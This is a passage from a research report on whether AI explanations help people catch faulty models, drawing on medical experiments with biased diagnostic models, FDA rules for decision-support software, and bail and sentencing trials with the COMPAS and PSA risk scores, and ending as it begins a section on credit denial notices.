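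Still, participants' skimming suggests a problem for oversight. They spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one, and the hidden instruction was in a case where the AI had agreed with everyone. If a doctor and an AI system make the same mistake, the doctor has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it. The doctor is more likely to pay attention to an explanation when the two disagree, but by then the doctor already knows something may be wrong.

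Real operators such as judges and doctors may have better reasons to read carefully, because their mistakes have more serious consequences. Mishra and colleagues' participants earned a fixed £2.50 for about 17 minutes' work, and they lost nothing if they gave a wrong answer about a car. But a loan officer with a hundred files to finish may read even less than a paid participant, and she may have seen so many correct recommendations that she no longer expects an error. Participants whose AI is wrong in one case out of four get far more practice at disagreeing with it than she does.

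The sessions were also too short to show how people learn. Sixteen or twenty decisions may not be enough to discover what kind of mistake a system makes, and Mishra and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right. Someone who uses the same system for a year might learn which of its reasons to distrust, or might equally stop reading them.

Short sessions also make the estimates of error detection less certain. Each person in the used-car experiment saw about four pieces of wrong advice, and the wrong advice for all 240 participants came from only 16 cars. If the errors on those cars were unusually hard to spot, no explanation could have helped much. Adding participants would not solve this problem without a wider range of errors.

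The three main experiments on narratives used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which newer systems have since surpassed, so the results may not hold for current models. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with some later models, found them similar, and did not expect different results. But better models make fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder for people to recognise.

Lack of expertise may be the most important limit on how much explanations help. Most participants in these experiments were lay people, who may not have known enough to recognise a bad reason even if they read it carefully. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the AI's wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes the same difference in research on skin cancer. Clinicians were more likely to catch the AI's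 errors than non-experts, who deferred to it even when it was wrong.

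## Medicine: do explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

American law gives developers of medical software a strong reason to explain the software's recommendations. If doctors can independently review the basis for those recommendations, the software may not count as a medical device, and the developer can then sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This in effect replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's, which is reasonable only if doctors tend to reject bad advice when they can see the basis for it.

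### The American exemption for reviewable software

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains how it interprets the law. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information of the kind found in patient records, guidelines and published studies.
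3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data the developer used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. These recommendations cover more than a list of SHAP values, and they include the test results that sceptics want. The guidance says that some developers may need to test usability, but its recommendations on independent review do not include measuring whether doctors reject wrong advice.

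Because the FDA recognises automation bias, it does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions, when a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

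Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that offers only one recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A doctor who sees a single option has no listed alternatives to compare it with, so has to rely more on reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

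### An experiment with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of the idea behind this rule. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

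The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. About half of them also saw saliency maps on the X-rays. For three of the six patients, the ratings came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained this model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model. Its saliency maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

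Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of help moved them from that baseline.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with saliency maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with saliency maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

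The biased model hurt clinicians' performance about four times as much as the ordinary model helped it. Saliency maps reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps might have undone almost two-thirds of the damage or added to it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the maps did not mitigate the harm. That is the right practical conclusion for a hospital, because clinicians with a biased model and an explanation still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

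But the experiment does not show that explanations are harmful. Estimated accuracy was slightly higher with them for both kinds of model. The estimates imply that a hospital using the model without explanations would lose accuracy overall if the model's ratings were biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With saliency maps, the threshold would be about 33% (4.4 ÷ 13.5). This advantage depends on two small differences that may be due to chance, and even if it is real, the maps provide only limited protection against a bad model.

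### Why clinicians missed a visible bias

To find the fault from one of the biased model's maps, a doctor must notice that the bright areas are bones, not lungs, and understand that these areas influenced the rating. She must then work out that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model is treating age as if it were pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both "what the explanation is communicating" and the explanation itself.

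Even a doctor who gets that far does not know that the rating is wrong, since many patients over 80 do have pneumonia. She might also think the model has found something subtle that she cannot see.

The bias would be much easier to see across many patients, since the model would keep rating older people as likely to have pneumonia. Each clinician saw only three biased ratings, whereas the people who inspected the COVID-19 models could look across a whole dataset.

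Some of these obstacles come from the saliency map. A sentence such as "Pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have made the bias explicit, and clinicians might have rejected it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations that name the factor a model used.

The study is also an indirect test of the American exemption. Software that analyses X-rays is regulated as a device whether or not it explains its output, and decisions about acute respiratory failure may be too urgent to qualify. A model that predicts risk from patient records, like the one that learned the asthma rule, is closer to what the exemption covers. The clinicians also didn't receive the information about training data and test results that the FDA recommends. An honest account of the biased model's training would have revealed the problem immediately, though developers can't disclose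 a bias they don't know about.

The clinicians were also working from written cases. On a ward, they could have examined the patient again, asked a colleague or ordered another test, any of which might have exposed a mistake. But they might also have been more tired and had less time to look at the map.

### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

Dermatologists have since tested a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for established visual signs of melanoma, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the signs and outlines where they are, so a dermatologist can check them.

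The study compared clinicians' diagnoses in three phases: without AI, with the model's diagnoses, and with both its diagnoses and its explanations. It measured accuracy as the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that clinicians identified correctly.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all AI diagnoses | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
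| Agreement with wrong AI diagnoses | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses clearly helped, but the further gain from explanations was not significant (p = 0.34). Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. They seemed to agree more often with its wrong diagnoses too, but that change could be due to chance (interval −1.2 to 10.9 points).

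These results fit the sceptics' view well, as does a smaller finding about uncertainty. In the last phase, the system also displayed its level of certainty, but clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 on the trust scale).

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

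The researchers suggest several reasons for the better result. Their new model was more accurate, and it showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier system showed every sign it detected. The dermatologists also only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their trust and confidence each time.

Part of the gain may also have come from practice or a second look, because everyone diagnosed the images without explanations and then diagnosed the same images with them. The researchers reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but the studies they cite are about radiology. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether repetition alone improved diagnoses.

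The follow-up also provides little evidence about catching errors. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, with or without explanations. Spillner and colleagues found something similar in lay people, who hurried when the AI agreed with them. When the AI was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to how much the dermatologists looked around.

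### Radiologists with a diagnosis, a list or a chain of thought

The most favourable result for explanations comes from an experiment with language models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group had no AI, and the other three had advice from GPT-4 in different forms:

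- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of possible diagnoses, here five with a short justification for each
- a chain of thought that led step by step to one diagnosis

| | Single diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
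| Right advice followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct. Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than radiologists without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list, not with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when it came with a chain of thought, and 25 to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation, which isn't evidence that the chain of thought helped them catch more errors. It seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to follow right advice, but not wrong advice. This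 is better than the result with used cars and innovation proposals, where written explanations seemed to weaken people's resistance to wrong advice.

Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right in 20 when asked to reason step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still showed a benefit. But when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They note that this second test leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference.

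The estimate for wrong advice is uncertain because GPT-4 made only four mistakes with a chain of thought, and 23 radiologists saw them. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, as the AI did in the used-car experiment.

The result for the list is more worrying. Doctors learn to make differential diagnoses so that they don't settle on one answer too early. Yet when the first suggestion on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that suggestion most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that naming five options made the list seem complete. The FDA's guidance includes a ranked list of options among its examples of formats that support a doctor's judgment without replacing it. One experiment with scans, which the exemption does not cover, is not enough to condemn the format, but it suggests that regulators should not assume that more options make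 doctors more independent.

### False explanations for insulin doses

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the explanation contained an accurate clue that the model was faulty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which a working model came with false explanations.

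One study tested a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations show how much each factor, such as recent blood glucose or earlier doses, raised or lowered the recommended dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past patients in three rounds at least a week apart, first without the model, then with its recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and the explanation. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

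| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The combination was significantly better than no AI. Explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's dose alone, but confidence kept rising.

For ten more patients, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they attached effects to the wrong factors, and specialists checked that the results made no medical sense. The clinicians, who did not know this, benefited less from the AI and in some cases did worse than without it. This especially affected the less experienced clinicians, who had also gained the most from the good explanations.

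This is a small exploratory test, with eight clinicians and ten patients. He and colleagues also measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so a fall in the score could partly mean that clinicians were sensibly less confident. Still, the result counts against the idea that clinicians simply ignore explanations. It also suggests that some of them did not recognise the nonsense explanations as nonsense, or they would have ignored them and relied on the dose.

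He and colleagues had doctors review early versions of the good explanations, then constrained the method so that its explanations agreed with medical knowledge. This made them easier to accept, but the constraints applied only to the explanations, not to the model that calculated the doses. If that model had learned something like the asthma rule, a method designed to avoid medically strange explanations might have hidden it from the doctor.

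### Doctors compared with lay people

Medical knowledge seems to protect people from persuasive explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw a language model's explanation or pictures of similar conditions.

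When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1%. When the AI was right, explanations helped them more than the other formats did. So explanations made lay people rely more on the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, much as in the experiments with predictions about income and school results. Explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

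The physicians were better at resisting wrong explanations. But explanations did not make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their confidence did match their accuracy more closely when they had explanations. That could be valuable, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

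This gives some support to requiring explanations for doctors, but much less to assuming that patients can use the same text to check a chatbot's diagnosis. It also suggests that studies of lay people probably overstate how easily explanations mislead professionals. Medical training is far from complete protection, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study and the less experienced clinicians in the insulin study were vulnerable despite having it.

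### How much of the evidence is strong?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They describe this evidence as "methodologically fragile". They rejected another 192 papers after reading them in full, 90 of them because the studies had not involved health professionals.

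The review of 51 studies found that feature attributions, including saliency maps, often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar examples or on medical concepts, such as the signs of melanoma, did better in several studies, for both decisions and opinions. The two dermatology experiments only modestly support this pattern, because one found no significant gain in accuracy and the other found a small one.

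The reviewers treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as being at high risk of bias. By that standard, the insulin experiment would be weak evidence, while the experiments by Jabbour, Chanda and Spitzer and their colleagues had enough participants. Other limitations matter too. The radiology experiment had 101 radiologists but very few wrong diagnoses, and the second dermatology experiment had no control group to show the effect of a second look. Jabbour and colleagues' study is the strongest on faulty models because it was large, randomised and deliberately included bad advice, but its estimate of how much explanations help is imprecise.

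None of these experiments measured patient outcomes. The insulin system has been in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, but its developers tested the explanations on past records. Chanda and colleagues call for studies in real clinics, where most moles are harmless and doctors know more about the patient than one image shows. Spitzer and colleagues also leave field experiments to future research. Such trials would need to record how often doctors overrode wrong advice with and without explanations.

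The experiments give little reason to let an explanation replace a test of the software. Clinicians sometimes make better decisions with explanations, particularly when the explanations refer to things they can check, but nobody has shown that explanations help them reliably catch a faulty model.

### The FDA considers testing the device

For generative AI, the FDA is considering a different approach that depends less on the doctor. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the proposal resembles the way medicine assesses new doctors. A device would first go through benchmark tests, which could cover whether it defers to a clinician when it should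 and whether how it communicates encourages automation bias. Its developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, ranging from past patient records to a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

Groups representing health care providers have urged the agency to put the responsibility on developers, arguing that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The provider groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but the experiments lend their argument some support.

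The discussion paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. New guidance could change how the FDA interprets the exemption for reviewable software, but only Congress can remove the exemption because it is in the statute.

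## Criminal justice: does an open risk score lead to better decisions?

In many American courts, a judge deciding on bail or a sentence sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The formula for COMPAS, the best-known score, is secret. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a published points system, so a judge can in principle follow the whole calculation. If understanding a score were enough for judges to use it well, the PSA should improve their decisions. Researchers have tested in real courts whether it does.

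### A secret score and a published one

| | COMPAS | PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northpointe (now Equivant), a private company | Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation |
| Inputs | More than 130, from the criminal file and an interview | Nine: eight on criminal history, plus age |
| Output | Scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent reoffending | Scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime |
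| Weights | Trade secret | Published |
| What the judge sees | A bar chart of the scores, with some questions and answers | The scores, the value of each input, the events behind it and a recommendation |

The PSA gives the judge a recommendation on whether to release the person without cash bail. This recommendation comes from a second formula, which each county or state adapts to its own laws and priorities.

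COMPAS may be no more complicated than the PSA. Studies that tried to reconstruct it suggest that it is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). If so, it is hard to understand mainly because its owner keeps the weights secret. There is also no clear sign that secret tools are more accurate. *Man and Machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

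### What Eric Loomis could not see

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. The sentences included six years in prison.

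Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the company had calculated it. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016), his COMPAS report listed 21 questions with answers, such as how many times police had arrested him before (12). He could point out a wrong answer, but not show how much correcting it would change his score. The judge had the same report and knew no more than he did. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

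No justice dissented from the ruling that judges could use COMPAS without seeing the weights. But they must give independent reasons for each sentence, and every COMPAS assessment must come with a written warning that:

- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
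- nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population
- its developers intended it for the state's corrections department, not for sentencing

These facts are about the tool in general, so they give a judge reason to doubt every score but don't show which scores are wrong.

The court also limited how judges may use the score, though the limits are hard to apply. A judge may use a low score to help identify people who can safely avoid prison, but may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison.

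Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over her objection. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

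### Do the warnings change decisions?

The law professor Danielle Citron criticised the ruling. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a note from a privacy group, quotes her saying people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". If she is right, a warning will do little.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings experimentally. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made no real difference,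 and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

Participants did follow the advice less often in one version, which added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for correct answers. But they became less likely to follow it when it was closer to the truth, which is the opposite of appropriate reliance.

The participants were not judges, and they made bail decisions, while the court wrote its warnings for sentencing. A judge who reads the same warning every week may take it more seriously than a juror does, or may stop noticing it. Still, the experiment does not support the court's expectation that warnings would help judges give each score the right weight.

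### The trial in Dane County

A year after the Loomis ruling, another Wisconsin court began a trial of the PSA. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide on bail in Dane County received the PSA report in a randomly chosen half of first hearings, as did the prosecution and defence. Nobody received the report in the other half.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the report and 58% when they did not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups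 also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA was not good at telling defendants apart. People with high scores for missing court were only slightly more likely to miss it than people with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to pay, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

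The PSA led commissioners to impose cash bail on about 13 more people in every 100 with a new-crime score of 5. As a rough calculation, if bail deterred 5% of those 13 from misconduct, that would be fewer than one person in every 100. Under those conditions, no explanation of the score could have made much difference to crime.

The first explanation matters more for the debate about openness. The PSA is simple in the way Rudin recommends, and its inputs look sensible, since past offences and missed court dates should help predict future ones. Researchers found its weakness in Dane County by comparing the scores with what defendants did. Reading the formula would not have revealed it, which supports the sceptics' case for testing.

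The county expanded the PSA without waiting for the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that eligible defendants in custody would generally have a PSA report from January 2020. The study's final report came four years later. Green would have required the evidence first. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow.

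### Judges in Utah mostly disagreed with the score

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had different results on how judges treat an open score. The judges made their first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They had the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal records they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also had the PSA report. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives the raw figures for 9,855 first arrests.

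The table shows them beside interim Dane County figures from a 2024 preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues. The agreement rates are sums of the published categories.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the PSA without having seen it | 70% | 42% |
| Judge agrees with the PSA after seeing it | 76% | 48% |
| Judge sees the PSA and is harsher than it recommends | 7% | 46% |
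| Judge sees the PSA and is more lenient than it recommends | 17% | 6% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. When judges disagreed with the score, those in Dane County were usually more lenient than it and those in Utah were usually harsher. Even when they had the report, Utah judges imposed cash bail on about 72% of the people it recommended releasing without cash bail.

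This is hard to reconcile with Citron's fear of excessive reliance, at least for this tool. Judges could see the PSA's inputs and its recommendation, and mostly kept to their own habits. But low agreement with the recommendations does not show that judges used the score well, since a judge who rejects half of them may be rejecting the good ones.

### Why a judge's mistakes are hard to count

To find out whether judges reject the right recommendations, researchers need to know which decisions were mistakes. In the medical experiments, a panel of specialists or a laboratory test usually provided the right answer. In bail cases, the right answer depends on what the defendant would have done if released, which researchers can't observe when the judge imposes cash bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

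The raw Utah figures can be misleading. Among people whose judges had not seen the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail against its recommendation were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released in line with it. The judges may have correctly spotted riskier people. But jail may also have kept some of the cash bail group out of trouble and made others more likely to offend later, and the two percentages cannot separate these possibilities.

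A randomised trial can solve part of the problem by showing whether a score changes the number of mistakes judges make, although it can't show the number itself. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without a score and 1,000 with one. Let *R* be the number of people in each group who would reoffend if released without cash bail. Nobody knows *R*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

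| Out of 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail imposed | 250 | 280 |
| Released and reoffended (missed risks) | 150 | 135 |
| Cash bail for people who would have reoffended | *R* − 150 | *R* − 135 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | 400 − *R* | 415 − *R* |
| Total mistakes | 550 − *R* | 550 − *R* |

Without the score, unnecessary cash bail is all cash bail minus the cases in which the person would have reoffended, or 250 − (*R* − 150) = 400 − *R*. When the researchers subtract one column from the other, *R* cancels out. The score in this example prevents 15 missed risks and causes 15 cases of unnecessary bail, so the total does not change. The method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so defendants should not know whether the judge saw it.

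The published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. The PSA did not significantly change the rate of mistakes, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. It did not clearly make the judge better at choosing when to override it. Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. So the judge's reluctance to follow the score was probably good on the whole, and a clearer explanation could have done harm if it increased compliance.

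The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, because they used interim data. The data may also reflect the habits of very few judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the first analysis of the trial looked at only one judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data.

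Even a perfect trial of a risk score that used new arrests as its outcome would measure new crimes imperfectly, because police never learn of many crimes and patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Missed court dates are easier to record accurately. Sentencing decisions are even harder to evaluate, because a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may be punishing a serious crime rather than making a prediction.

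### When judges depart from the advice

Evidence from outside the trials also suggests that judges often don't follow risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) on Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often overrode the score's recommendations, and its influence fell over time. They tended to depart from it based on the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones.

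Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption could be too optimistic if judges had noticed dangers that the score missed.

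Some judges do seem to notice relevant details of a case. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), also described in the review, some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a weak indicator of risk.

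An open score could help judges by showing them what it already counts. A judge who knows that it includes a defendant's missed court dates, for example, can avoid counting them twice and concentrate on what the score leaves out. This is a sensible argument for publishing the inputs, but the Virginia and Angelova studies do not test it, because neither compared judges who understood the score with judges who did not.

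In the wider literature, the effects of risk scores look small. Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat lower rates of incarceration and reoffending where courts or agencies used risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have been modest at most.

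### Lay people and the missing trial with judges

Laboratory experiments, which usually recruit lay people, avoid the selective labels problem by using old cases in which the defendant was released and the outcome is known. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in Green and Chen (2019) who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. However, it affected the two groups differently when the defendants were high-risk, so participants did not always respond to the same score in the same way. The same review reports that participants in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the machine's advice.

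These findings are about advice rather than explanations. The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to the question. Adding explanations to predictions of reoffending did not change how lay people relied on the AI. But this is one experiment, and its participants had neither the training nor the caseload of a judge.

No published trial appears to have compared sitting judges who see only a risk score with judges who see the same score and the reasons for it. The Dublin court study tested explanations on people who imagined losing a case, not on judges. The Dane County and Utah trials compared an open score with no score. They show that openness is not enough to make a score useful, but neither tested a secret score, which judges might have used even less well.

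A trial that tests explanations with judges would need a score that separates high-risk from low-risk defendants better than the PSA did in Dane County. Otherwise, judges could understand the score fully and still have little reason to change their decisions.

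## Credit: do reasons for refusal expose errors?

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before legislators worried about AI. The reasons go to the applicant, who knows her own finances better than a doctor or judge knows a stranger's case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, describes Congress's aims in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Congress expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less. It also expected applicants to learn how to improve their credit, and to correct the mistake when a lender had "acted on misinformation or inadequate information".

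A notice could therefore make lending safer in three ways. The applicant might correct wrong data or successfully challenge a decision that was wrong for some other reason, and lenders might avoid models whose refusals they cannot explain.

### How the American notice works

Two federal laws apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with the CFPB's Regulation B, requires lenders to give reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers information from outside companies, mainly credit bureaus. After a refusal, the process runs as follows:

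1. Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant. Similar duties apply when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.
2. The lender identifies the principal reasons. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.
3. It sends her the reasons or, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains, tells her that she has a right to request them.
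4. If it used a credit report, it must say so. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. These factors do not replace the lender's own reasons.
5. She can get a free copy of the report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any errors, according to Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide.

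The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, explains how a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. The example below uses invented figures to show both methods for an applicant who scored 41 points against a pass mark of 50.

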